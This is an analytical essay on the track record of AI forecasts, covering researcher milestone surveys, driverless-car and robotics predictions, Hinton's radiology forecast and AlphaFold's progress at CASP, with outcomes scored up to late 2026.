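Experts also expected AI to master *Angry Birds*, a phone game in which the player fires birds from a slingshot to knock down structures, by about 2020. The game looks much easier than Go, but the best human players were still ahead of AI in 2023. One likely reason is that laboratories put less effort into it. Beating the world's best Go player brought DeepMind worldwide attention, and no laboratory could expect the same from *Angry Birds*. A forecaster who considers only how hard a game is for people will overlook how much effort laboratories are likely to put into it.

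By 2026 forecasters were asking about general-purpose models, not built for any particular game. In January Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster, gave an 80% chance that by the end of the year such a model would play Pokémon, or a similarly difficult game, at least as well as a typical ten-year-old, with no special training for the game and only a generic set of software tools. In May Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 finished *Pokémon Red*, after about 112,000 steps over several months. In June Claude Fable finished *Pokémon FireRed* in about 50 hours, which Cotra thought was not far from a ten-year-old's time. When she checked her forecasts in August, in Planned Obsolescence (2026), she counted the milestone as met.

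Pokémon is an old game, and a model could have learned from the many guides to it on the web. Cotra tried to avoid this problem in her harder forecast by using a new game, *Slay the Spire 2*, and a model that had not trained on guides. She gave a 20% chance that an AI would win as often as a top player with 50 hours of practice. None had by mid-August. The best attempt she found used software tailored to the game and won 6 of 10 runs at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 runs two levels up.

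## The milestone surveys of AI researchers, 2016 to 2024

The forecast dates above for poker, StarCraft, *Angry Birds* and translation all come from a 2016 survey. Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, and her colleagues asked 352 machine-learning researchers when AI would reach each of 32 milestones. She has since repeated the survey three times with nearly the same questions. Seven years later, the 2016 forecasts looked very accurate, but those from the 2022 survey looked poor within a year.

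### Who answered

In 2016, Grace surveyed researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two of the leading machine-learning conferences, and 21% of those invited replied. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which presented the results, reports that 65% of respondents had seen faster progress in their field in the second half of their careers than in the first.

Each respondent saw only a few of the milestones. In 2023 Grace and colleagues gave each person four tasks and got about 250 answers per task. If the 2016 survey used a similar split, each milestone got only a few dozen answers, so chance alone could have moved a median by a year or more.

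According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, the team tries to get a representative sample by writing to every author it can reach, keeping the invitation vague about the topic, paying respondents and sending many reminders. In 2023, 15% of those invited took part. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely to reply than others and expected human-level AI about 11 years earlier, so a fuller sample would probably have given somewhat earlier dates.

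### How the 2016 answers scored

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, graded the list in June 2023. By his count, six milestones had come earlier than the median forecast and six later. Only *Angry Birds* fell outside the researchers' range, since they had been 90% sure that AI would beat the best players by then. Their median date for AI to write a good high-school history essay was 2023, which he judged exactly right.

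The dates in his table give a slightly less even result, with six milestones early, two in the predicted year and eight late. That count treats a milestone met half a year after its predicted date as late, and it leaves out translation, which was due in 2023 itself. The six early milestones, all in language, code, speech or vision, came four or five years ahead of the median. Three of the late ones were met within a year of their predicted dates. The other five were still unmet: three video-game milestones, folding laundry and telephone banking. The researchers had underestimated progress in language and overestimated it in games and robotics, and these errors roughly cancelled out.

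Grading the list in 2023 also left out the forecasts with the most room for error. A milestone with a median forecast of 2026 could be counted only if it was reached early. The researchers had put the two hardest mathematical milestones in 2051 and 2066, so nobody could yet say that those dates were too early.

The span between the 10% and 90% dates is an 80% interval, not a 90% interval as Alexander calls it. If the panel were calibrated, about one outcome in five should fall outside that range, so a single miss suggests that the 2016 ranges were, if anything, too wide.

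### The 2022 rerun

Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 and got about 740 responses, only 45 of them from people who had also answered in 2016. When Alexander graded the new forecasts a year later, nine milestones had arrived earlier than the median forecast and none had arrived later. Eight of the nine arrived before the date by which the researchers had given them a 10% chance.

The fact that no milestone had arrived later than forecast by June 2023 is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the earliest median date in the 2022 survey was 2024, for *Angry Birds*. The eight very early arrivals are stronger evidence. If the forecasts were well calibrated, about three of the 32 milestones should ever arrive before their 10% dates, but eight did so within a year, though one good language model can meet several at once.

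Alexander may have undercounted the milestones that arrived early. In his table for the 2016 survey, he marks two more as met, transcribing accented speech (in 2022) and building a three-dimensional scene from a video (in 2021), but in his table for the 2022 survey he marks both as unmet. Counting both as met would raise his total from nine to eleven.

AI had already reached some of the milestones when the researchers answered. Pluribus beat poker professionals in 2019, but the median forecast in the 2022 survey put that level of play in 2027. Alexander dates AI's first simple Python programs and its sorting of unfamiliar objects into classes to 2021, but the researchers forecast both for 2025. Respondents may have assumed that nobody would ask about a solved problem, and so taken the questions to be about something harder.

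Alexander checked that explanation against ChatGPT, which OpenAI released about three months after the survey closed. His judges ruled that it met five milestones that were still unmet during the survey. The researchers' median forecasts had put those five between four and ten years away. If the judges were right, the researchers had misjudged unsolved tasks about as badly as solved ones.

The panel was also poor at predicting the order in which AI would master the tasks. The correlation between the predicted and actual orders was only 0.1 to 0.2, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. The researchers expected AI to master *Angry Birds* first.

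### Dates that recede

Alexander then compared the two sets of medians. Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for the median milestone moved three years later. Twenty-seven of the 32 dates moved later and five moved earlier. If the researchers had learned nothing new in that time, the dates should have stayed the same. A forecast that drifts at this rate gets only half a year closer each year, so a milestone "ten years away" would take twenty years to arrive.

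This kind of drift can make a panel look accurate once and badly wrong later. Suppose researchers always say a moderately hard task is "six years away". They would predict 2022 if asked in 2016 and 2028 if asked in 2022. If AI masters the task in 2023, the first forecast is one year too early and the second is five years too late, although both came from the same habit. Alexander suspects that many respondents did something like this, choosing a number of years that sounded right for the task's difficulty instead of working out a date.

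The medians support him. In 2016, 15 of the 32 were exactly ten years away. In 2022, 16 were exactly five years away and another six exactly ten. People naturally choose round numbers when they are unsure, but this makes it hard to give the 2016 panel much credit for hitting a particular year.

Some drift is reasonable, though. A forecaster who gives a task a 10% chance of being solved in any year should put the median between six and seven years away. If a year passes without success and nothing else changes, the median should still be that far away. This doesn't justify the change in the poker forecast, which moved eight years later after a program had already succeeded. It also does little to justify the drift on the language tasks, because language models improved enormously between the two surveys.

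The change of respondents could also explain some of the drift, though *Forecasting AI Progress*, a survey from late 2019, makes that less likely. It surveyed some of the 2016 respondents again along with new ones, and the new group's views on advanced AI were similar to those of the 2016 sample.

### How the wording moves the dates

The fixed-probability and fixed-year versions of a question should produce the same dates, but Alexander found a clear case in the 2016 survey where they did not. Researchers said AI would have a 50% chance of sorting unfamiliar objects into classes by about 2020, but when asked how likely this was by 2026, they also said 50%. Alexander dates the milestone to 2021, so the fixed-probability answer, which he used for scoring, was nearly right, and the fixed-year answer was five years too late.

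Asking how likely a milestone is by fixed years generally produces later dates than asking when it will reach a fixed probability. Scoring the fixed-year answers instead would therefore make the 2016 survey's even record look more like underprediction of progress. The gap can be very large for distant milestones. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The fixed-probability group put the 50% date 17 years away, and the fixed-year group put it 34 years away.

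The choice of noun in the question matters even more. The same surveys also asked when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than human workers, which should be much the same event.

| Survey | Every task, 50% date | Every occupation, 50% date |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

Grace and colleagues do not know why the dates differ by so much. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after questions on truck drivers, surgeons and other specific workers, and thinking about real jobs may have made automation seem harder. Some respondents may also have imagined employers adopting the machines, despite the instruction to consider only feasibility.

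The forecasts also depend on how analysts process the answers. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts must choose which curve to fit to each person's answers and how to combine the curves. In the 2016 survey, the median answer for full automation of labour was 100 years, while the combined forecast was 122 years.

A miss of two or three years on one of these milestones is therefore weak evidence of either skill or bias, since a different question format could have produced or removed it. Misses of ten years or more are much harder to explain by the question format.

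### The 2023 and 2024 surveys

The 2023 survey took place in October, after the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and the drift reversed. Of the 32 repeated milestones, 21 moved earlier and 11 later. The forecast dates moved one year earlier on average, and a year had passed since the previous survey, so the expected wait shrank by about two years.

Grace and colleagues also added seven tasks. The combined forecast gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI would build a payment-processing website from scratch and fine-tune a language model without help. The researchers still expected mathematics to take much longer. They forecast 22 years until AI could prove theorems publishable in top journals and 27 until it could solve a problem like those on the Millennium Prize list. Alexander's 2022 median for publishable theorems was 15 years, so the panel's forecast seems to have moved later when it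 should have moved earlier, though a difference in how the answers were combined may account for part of the change.

AI Impacts was still preparing the 2024 results in October 2025 and had published them by September 2026. The survey had 1,580 respondents, fewer than in 2023. The report, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, is subtitled "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", which suggests that expectations kept moving earlier. They may still not have moved far enough, since Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored a wider set of forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that AI experts had done better than superforecasters but had still underestimated progress.

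### The original milestones in December 2026

More of the dates forecast in 2016 have now passed, and AI has met some milestones long before their forecast dates. The table rescores twelve of the milestones. It keeps Alexander's dates for those he counted as met, and marks the entries that a reasonable judge could dispute.

| Milestone | 2016 median | 2022 median | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
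| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | met 2019 |
| Write Python code for algorithms like quicksort | 2026 | 2025 | met 2021 |
| Transcribe accented speech as well as a human | 2026 | 2027 | met 2022 |
| Answer easily searched factual questions better than an expert | 2021 | 2026–27 | met 2022 (disputable) |
| Answer questions that have no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | met 2022 |
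| Explain a game-playing AI's moves | 2026 | 2031 | met 2022 (disputable) |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | met 2022 or 2023 |
| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 2023 | 2027 | met, year disputable |
| Match the top competitors in the Putnam competition | 2051 | 2027 | met 2025 |
| Prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals | 2066 | 2037 | met 2026 (disputable) |
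| Fold laundry | 2021–22 | 2027 | disputable |
| Beat the best StarCraft players | 2020 | 2025 | no known win |

The Python milestone is the easiest to judge, because anyone can run the code. It is nearly as clear that AI can write the history essay, but less clear when it first could. Alexander gives 2023 in his table but writes in his text that AI began producing such essays in 2022. Depending on the year used, the 2016 panel's most celebrated forecast was either exactly right or a year late. The full question also required the essay to get past plagiarism detectors, and it was written before there was software to detect AI-written prose.

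Two of the milestones credited to ChatGPT count as met only on a generous reading. The milestone for factual answers required a system that finds them on the internet, and ChatGPT could not search the web when it came out. The milestone for game moves required an explanation that would feel complete to a layman, so a fluent but false explanation could qualify. Dating both milestones a year or two later would make the 2022 panel's errors smaller, but neither milestone would have arrived later than forecast.

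The translation milestone has no obvious completion date. Language models now translate most kinds of text between major languages at least as well as a fluent amateur, but they reached that level gradually and at different times for different languages.

The Putnam is a six-hour mathematics competition for North American undergraduates. In 2025, DeepSeekMath-V2, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 problems, while the best human entrant scored 90. The model used a great deal of computation and was not tested in the official contest, so a strict judge might want a result under exam conditions. Measured against this result, the median forecast in the 2016 survey was about 26 years too late, and the median in the 2022 survey was about two years too late.

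In 2026, AI systems proved theorems worthy of the top journals, 40 years before the 2016 survey's median forecast and 11 years before the 2022 survey's. However, the milestone's full wording required a system to produce such theorems routinely and autonomously, and to come up with the statements as well as the proofs. Much of the best-known AI work has settled conjectures that people had posed, so someone could reasonably date the milestone later. Even then, the 2016 median would be decades too late unless progress stopped.

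These two results change how both panels should be judged. Alexander wrote in 2023 that when the 2016 researchers were wrong, they were only slightly wrong. That was true of the forecasts whose dates had arrived, but their largest errors were in mathematics, where the forecast dates were still far in the future. The 2022 panel did much better on mathematics, because it had forecast the Putnam milestone 24 years earlier than the 2016 panel had, and publishable theorems 29 years earlier.

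The laundry milestone is the hardest to judge. The survey's full wording required a robot to fold clothes as quickly and as well as the median clothing-shop employee. Robots have folded clothes in public demonstrations for years, and in 2024 the American company Physical Intelligence showed one emptying a dryer and folding the contents. A demonstration on garments the company chose doesn't establish that a robot can keep pace with shop staff on unfamiliar ones. The 2016 median forecast was two or three years too early if the 2024 demonstration counts, and further off if the milestone requires a timed comparison. The 2022 median forecast of 2027 could still be right.

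## Driverless cars, robots and radiology: forecasts that came due too soon

Forecasts about driverless cars were mostly too optimistic, unlike those about mathematics, which were too pessimistic. Between 2012 and 2019, leaders of Google, Tesla, Ford and other companies predicted self-driving cars by various dates around 2020, and nearly all of those dates passed without the promised cars. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in more than a dozen American metropolitan areas, so some of these forecasts were wrong only about the date or the number of cars.

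### What the companies promised

The table below compares eight of these forecasts with what happened. Ford's forecast was for a "Level 4" car, which never needs a human to take over as long as it stays within a specified area and conditions.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google, 2012 | ordinary people will experience driverless cars within five years | Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened driverless rides to the public near Phoenix in October 2020 | date, by three years |
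| Carlos Ghosn, Nissan, 2013 | several self-driving models by 2020 | Nissan's 2020 models needed an attentive driver | capability |
| Elon Musk, Tesla, 2015 | "complete autonomy" in about two years | Tesla's cars still needed a supervising driver | capability |
| Mark Fields, Ford, 2016 | a Level 4 car with no steering wheel, in high volume for ride services, by 2021 | Ford launched none, and its partner Argo AI shut down in 2022 | capability |
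| John Zimmer, Lyft, 2016 | self-driving cars give most Lyft rides within five years | people drove nearly all of them | scale |
| General Motors, 2017 | driverless taxis at scale in big cities in 2019 | its Cruise service opened to the public in San Francisco in 2022 and stopped in 2023 | date, then scale |
| Waymo, 2018 | up to 20,000 Jaguars, enough for a million trips a day, by about 2022 | about 4,500 vehicles and over half a million trips a week in November 2026 | scale |
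| Elon Musk, Tesla, 2019 | over a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | none | capability and scale |

Carmakers that promised to sell driverless cars failed because the technology wasn't capable enough. Robotaxi companies came closer because they could limit their cars to streets they had mapped and take them off the road in bad weather. Brin's forecast is borderline because members of the public rode in Waymo's cars from 2017, but with an employee behind the wheel.

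Whether Musk's 2019 forecast came true depends on its wording. *AGI Has Been Delayed*, by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, quotes a news report in which Musk promised a million cars with self-driving hardware. Tesla sold roughly that many cars with the cameras, but had no software that could drive them unsupervised. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, also tracks 20 forecasts that executives made in 2017. Eighteen had come due by the end of 2025, and none had come true on time.

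### Driverless taxis in late 2026

Waymo runs by far the largest driverless ride service in the United States. According to Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026), its November 2026 recall covered its whole fleet of 4,488 driverless vehicles. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* counts 15 metropolitan areas with driverless rides, while Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026) counts 13. Bloomberg estimates in Herger's *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (2026) put more than half the cars in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix.

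Waymo said in November that it was giving "over half a million trips each week", about double its figure for April 2025, as the forecasting site FutureSearch notes. California alone had about 357,000 a week in September, according to state data in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Four years after the 2018 forecast's target date, Waymo has reached roughly a fourteenth of the seven million weekly trips the forecast implied. It now plans to have about 20,000 vehicles, the same number it gave in 2018, by the end of 2027, according to *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026).

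Some of Waymo's newer dates are slipping too. The Miami Herald reported that the company aimed to pass a million paid rides a week during 2026, which FutureSearch considers highly improbable. Waymo had planned to start commercial service in London in September, but Popa (2026), in *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas*, found that it still had no permit mid-month.

Other American companies are well behind. Amazon's Zoox runs small services in Las Vegas and San Francisco. Brooks reports in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that Tesla's taxis still had a human driver on board or following in a chase car in mid-2026. In China, Baidu reported 250,000 driverless rides a week in late 2025.

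### Rodney Brooks's scorecards

On 1 January 2018, Brooks published a list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics, AI and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050. He explains in *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01* (Brooks, 2021) that he did this because the press and the public were treating changes such as the end of truck driving as imminent. In most of the predictions, he gave a year and said that something would happen no earlier than that.

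| Prediction | Date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in a major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | not before 2021 | disputable: Waymo opened in Phoenix's suburbs in October 2020 |
| Driverless taxis in a major US city, with free choice of pick-up and drop-off | not before 2032 | missed by about eight years, unless remote help disqualifies Waymo |
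| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | not before 2028 | likely to hold |
| A "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | disputable |
| A conversational agent with long-term context, in general use | 2025 | disputable |
| A laboratory robot that carries a package from a vehicle to inside the front door | not before 2025 | held |
| A laboratory robot that can get around almost any US home | not before 2026 | held |
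| Dexterous robot hands generally available | 2030 to 2040 | open |

Brooks was right about the main point. Many readers in 2018 thought his forecasts were very pessimistic, but he has since judged them slightly too optimistic overall. He had distinguished the speed of research from the speed at which companies can deploy a complicated machine, while the executives had mostly confused the two.

His clearest miss is the 2032 prediction. He conceded in January 2025 that Waymo's San Francisco service looked and felt like the one he had described, eight years early, but he doesn't count it because remote staff help the cars when they get stuck. But to settle the 50-city prediction in mid-2026, he relaxed his definition to include Waymo-style services. By that definition, the 2032 prediction failed in 2024.

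He may also overstate how much help the cars need. In his January 2026 scorecard, he describes human intervention as "believed to be every few miles", but the California data that Hubbard cites show 4.9 remote-assistance stops per 1,000 miles, or about one every 200 miles. That figure may leave out help that a car gets without stopping. The service still needs staff to answer about four such requests per 100 rides, contrary to what the executives promised in 2017.

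Brooks counts his prediction of a "next big thing" in AI as correct, citing large language models. They became prominent in 2023, within his range of dates, and the paper behind them had already been published when he made the prediction. But he had predicted something beyond deep learning, and language models are deep-learning systems. He is harder on himself about conversational agents, saying that they still lack a proper memory of past events. Chatbots have been able to carry notes from one conversation to the next since 2024, so a more lenient judge could call that prediction about right.

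The form of Brooks's predictions makes his record look better than it is. A "no earlier than" date can fail only if the event comes early, so someone who wrote "not before 2100" beside every item would have a nearly perfect score today. Brooks gave no probabilities and does his own scoring. In January 2023, Slashdot reported that he expected progress to be "even slower than I thought five years ago". A year later, the Los Angeles Times column *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) called the sceptics "ultimately validated" because authorities had ordered robotaxis off the streets. The order applied to Cruise, and Waymo opened its San Francisco service to everyone in June 2024.

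### Robot hands and legs

Robot hands have often looked closer to everyday use in demonstrations than they were. In 2019 OpenAI showed a robot hand turning the faces of a Rubik's cube. A conventional program worked out the moves, so the achievement was the hand's dexterity, and it finished only 20% of the hardest scrambles. *SpeedFolding* (Avigal et al., 2022) described two robot arms that folded 30 to 40 crumpled garments an hour, while earlier systems folded six at most. In 2024 a Stanford University team showed a wheeled robot cooking shrimp after about 50 human demonstrations of each task, but in many of the popular videos a person was steering the robot by remote control.

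The median forecast in the 2016 survey was that robots would be able to assemble any Lego set by about 2024, but no robot is yet known to have this ability. Robots at Carnegie Mellon University built small models from basic bricks in 2025, but a commercial set can have hundreds of small, oddly shaped parts.

Factories are easier for robots than homes because engineers can control what the robots encounter. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026), Google DeepMind reports that a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. This was a proof of concept, and one failure in 25 would stop a fast line every few minutes unless the robot could recover without help. General-purpose language models can also control a robot's body to some extent. For *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), Artificial Analysis tested them on ten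 tasks with a simulated humanoid, and the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. The simulation leaves out many of the difficulties of handling real objects, such as slippery packaging and worn robot joints.

In mid-2026 Brooks wrote that the "homes" in companies' videos of humanoid robots are film sets with wide, clear walkways, and that no laboratory had shown a robot coping with the steps and clutter of an ordinary house. He has decades of experience building robots, but he also runs a company that sells a different kind, which gives him a reason to be critical. Most recently, he predicted that robot hands in practical use will remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036.

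Running robots have improved faster than forecast. In the 2016 survey, the median forecast for when a two-legged robot would beat the fastest people in a five-kilometre race through city streets was about 2028. At Beijing's robot half marathon in April 2025, the winning robot took 2 hours 40 minutes, equivalent to about 38 minutes for five kilometres. A year later, a robot from the Chinese company Honor ran the half marathon distance in 50 minutes 26 seconds, faster than the human world record. At that pace it would cover five kilometres in just under 12 minutes, compared with the human road record of 12 minutes 49 seconds. A strict reading of the milestone could still require a five-kilometre race against human runners. Otherwise, robots reached it about two years early, so physical tasks do not always take longer than forecast.

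### Hinton and the radiologists

In November 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of AlexNet's three creators, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten, a deadline that passed last month.

Employers still want radiologists. The New York Times reported in 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had over 400 of them, 55% more than in 2016. American training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology in 2025 (Mousa, 2025, *AI isn't replacing radiologists*). A student who followed Hinton's advice in 2016 would have passed up a well-paid career in a field that is short of staff.

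Hinton's forecast about reading scans held up better than his advice about training radiologists. In a Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening that reported early results in 2023, doctors working with AI found at least as many cancers as pairs of doctors without it, and did 44% fewer readings. But most approved programs look for one or a few conditions and can fail in a new setting. Zech and colleagues (2018) trained a network to detect pneumonia and found that it did worse on X-rays from other hospitals in three of five comparisons. General-purpose models have improved quickly since then. On a set of 50 difficult cases from 2025, radiologists got 83% right and GPT-5 got 30%, but Gemini 3 Pro reached 51% within about two months. Those results are a year old and probably understate what current models can do.

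Reading scans is also only part of a radiologist's job. Mousa cites a study in which radiologists spent about 36% of their time interpreting images. They also choose which scan to do, discuss results with other doctors, carry out biopsies and teach. A hospital that reads scans faster may order more of them, and the law usually still requires a doctor to sign the report. Hinton told the Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. If so, his forecast was about capability, and his conclusion about employment did not follow from it.

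### Which obstacles remain

Hans Moravec, a roboticist, wrote in *Mind Children* (1988) that computers could match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers far more easily than they could acquire a one-year-old's perception and mobility. People now call this Moravec's paradox. The usual explanation is that evolution refined seeing and moving over hundreds of millions of years, so people do them without noticing the work involved, while abstract reasoning is recent and feels difficult. The paradox applies much less than it did, because machines are now good at recognising objects and running, though it still holds for tasks done with the hands. It never explained radiology, where reading a scan takes people years to learn and proved easier to automate than the rest of the job.

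A shortage of data better explains why robots' hands have lagged behind their legs. Language models learned from text that people had already put on the web, but nobody had recorded the forces in billions of human grasps. OpenAI closed its robotics team in 2021 partly for this reason. A running robot can practise in simulation because the physics of feet on a hard road is fairly simple, but cloth and soft packaging are much harder to simulate. Brooks argues that companies are also collecting the wrong data, because video of hands at work doesn't include touch. The shortage has mostly ended for driving. Waymo's cars were covering about six million driverless miles a week by late November, according to FutureSearch.

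That mileage also changes what a company can prove about safety. Americans had about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles when Kalra and Paddock (2016) wrote *Driving to Safety*. If a car has that same death rate, *r* per mile, its chance of driving *n* miles without a death is e^(−*rn*). That chance falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*r*, or 275 million miles. A test fleet of 100 cars would have needed more than a decade to drive that far. Waymo now does it in about 46 weeks. However, a major software change partly restarts the count, and miles on city streets are weak evidence of safety on freeways.

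Rare dangerous situations, the "edge cases" Brooks was writing about in 2017, remain a serious obstacle. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars met more than 7,000 dark traffic lights and sent so many requests for human confirmation that some waited in the road and blocked junctions. In 2026 Waymo's cars drove into freeway construction zones. According to a recall notice quoted in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*, the software sometimes failed to recognise the zone and sometimes put too much weight on avoiding other hazards. Waymo stopped freeway rides in May and resumed them at the end of July. On 5 November three of its cars drove into another construction zone, as the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). California then barred the company's driverless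 cars from the state's freeways, and Waymo suspended freeway rides everywhere.

Physical work also demands more reliability than most office work, because a robot often cannot undo a mistake. If a chore has 100 steps and a robot gets each one right 99% of the time, it finishes without error only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds 90% of the time. A video of one successful run gives a forecaster little evidence of which robot it shows. Waymo partly avoided this problem by limiting where its cars go and paying people to help them remotely. This let it open a service years before the technology met Brooks's standard. A household robot could use remote help too, but customers would have to let a stranger see inside their homes.

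Hardware still limits how fast driverless cars and robots can spread. A software company can offer a new model to millions of people within days, while Waymo has to buy and equip every car. Herger puts the cost of its newest vehicle at $98,000 to $115,000, down from about $200,000 for the Jaguar. Humanoid robots were at a much earlier stage in January 2026, when Brooks wrote that their batteries lasted minutes and that they could not get up after a fall without human help.

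## Protein structure prediction and AlphaFold, 2018 to 2020

In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of most proteins in a blind test about as accurately as a laboratory could measure them. Biologists said afterwards that this came years or decades earlier than they had expected, but hardly any of them had published a forecast of when it would happen. The best evidence of what specialists expected comes from two essays by Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist who was working on the same problem.

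### From sequence to shape

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids, called the sequence, cheaply from DNA, but measuring the shape can take years of laboratory work. DeepMind's *AlphaFold* (2020) puts the number of known sequences at 180 million and the number of known shapes at about 170,000. The biochemist Christian Anfinsen argued in 1972 that the sequence should fully determine the shape, so in principle a computer could calculate the shape from the sequence. A computer can't try every possibility, because a typical protein could take something like 10³⁰⁰ shapes.

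By the early 1990s several groups were reporting rapid progress, but some may have been "predicting" structures they already knew, according to *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, 2021). To rule this out, a group of scientists led by John Moult founded CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction), a contest held every two years since 1994. The organisers collect sequences of proteins whose structures are not yet public, so entrants can't have memorised the answers, a common worry with AI benchmarks. Teams usually have three weeks to submit predictions, and the assessors don't know which team sent which prediction.

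CASP's main score, the global distance test (GDT), runs from 0 to 100. An assessor lays the predicted structure over the measured one and checks one carbon atom in each amino acid. The score is the average of the percentages of these atoms that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) of their correct positions. If those percentages are 60, 80, 92 and 100, the score is 83. A score near 20 is little better than random, a score of 50 means the overall fold is right, and above 80 the details increasingly match too.

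Moult treats a score of about 90 as competitive with experiment. The threshold is below 100 because laboratory measurements contain errors and packing proteins into a crystal can distort their shape. Lupas and colleagues say that predictions match experimental accuracy only above 95.

### Scores on the hardest proteins

The hardest targets are proteins with no detectable relative of known structure for a program to copy. Predictions for these were essentially random in 1994. In *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018), AlQuraishi writes that the best scores were nearly flat for about ten years before 2012, then improved slightly in 2014 and greatly in 2016.

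The later gains came from comparing related proteins across many species. When two amino acids touch, a mutation in one often goes with a matching mutation in the other, so a program can guess from these pairs which parts of the chain are in contact. Better statistical methods improved the guesses up to 2016, and deep neural networks improved them again in 2018. The table gives results for the hardest targets. Team scores are from AIhub's *AlphaFold advances protein folding research* (2020), and the rest are from CASP's website.

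| Contest | Best team's median GDT | Average GDT of the best predictions from any team | Precision of the best contact guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | – | – | 27% |
| 2016 | about 40 | 52.9 | 47% |
| 2018 | under 60 | 65.7 | 70% |
| 2020 | 87.0 | – | about 70% |

The second GDT column is higher because it uses the best prediction for each protein, regardless of which team submitted it. AlphaFold 2's median GDT in 2020 was 92.4 across all targets, easy and hard.

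### What AlphaFold 2 did differently

DeepMind first entered in 2018 and won. That system, AlphaFold 1, worked in three steps:

1. It collected related sequences and reduced them to statistics about which amino acids change together.
2. A neural network used the statistics to estimate, for each pair of amino acids, how likely each possible distance between them was. It also estimated the angles at which the chain twists at each amino acid, which gave a first rough shape.
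3. A separate procedure adjusted that shape until its distances fitted the estimated ones as well as possible.

AlphaFold 2 was an almost entirely new design. *AlphaFold 2 is here*, an explanation by a protein research group at Oxford, and AlQuraishi's second essay, *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020), describe the main steps:

1. The system searches for related sequences and for any similar structures that are already known.
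2. A neural network works on the sequences themselves instead of a statistical summary. It uses its current estimate of the shape to decide which sequences to concentrate on, then uses those sequences to improve the estimate.
3. A second network turns the result into a position for every atom.
4. The system feeds the predicted structure back to the first network and repeats the process.

DeepMind trained the two networks together, so an error in the final shape led to corrections at every stage. AlphaFold 1's network had learned to predict distances and angles, but not the final shape. Predicted distances can each look plausible and still be impossible to fit together in three dimensions.

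### What specialists expected

AlQuraishi estimated in 2018 that AlphaFold 1 had made nearly two contests' worth of progress in one, or about 1.8 times the average pace from 2012 to 2016. He wrote that the mean score would reach about 85 in four years if that faster trend continued, but he saw no real reason to assume it would without new ideas. He also suspected that people had left the contest a little too optimistic, because DeepMind's entry into the field was a one-time event. KDnuggets' *A Summary of DeepMind's Protein Folding Upset at CASP13* (2019) repeated the four-year estimate.

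AlphaFold 2 reached 87 on the hardest targets in two years. AlQuraishi's published forecast was about two years too late, and it depended on a trend he doubted. In his 2020 essay, he said he had privately expected scores above 90 for most proteins only in the late 2020s. That would be an error of seven years or more, but he wrote it down only after seeing the result. Shortly before the scores became public, he heard that DeepMind would declare the problem solved and guessed a median of about 80, which was still 12 points too low.

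CASP's organisers, Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2019), wrote in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* that the 2018 methods "essentially solve" the overall fold of single proteins that have enough known relatives. They expected further refinement by the next contest but published no numerical forecast.

In 2008, the CASP organisers added a contest category for refining rough predictions because they believed that learning from known structures could produce only approximate predictions and that atomic accuracy would require simulating physics. AlphaFold 2 reached atomic accuracy without such simulations. In their report on the 2020 contest, *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021), the organisers acknowledged that their assumption was probably wrong.

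The assessors' behaviour during the contest is better evidence of surprise than later statements. At a meeting in August 2020, when they knew the leading team only as group 427, one assessor said the team was either close to solving the problem or had cheated. Lupas and his colleagues had laboratory data on a membrane protein but had failed for almost a decade to work out its structure, so nobody could have looked up the answer. Lupas and his colleagues solved it readily when they used group 427's prediction as a starting point.

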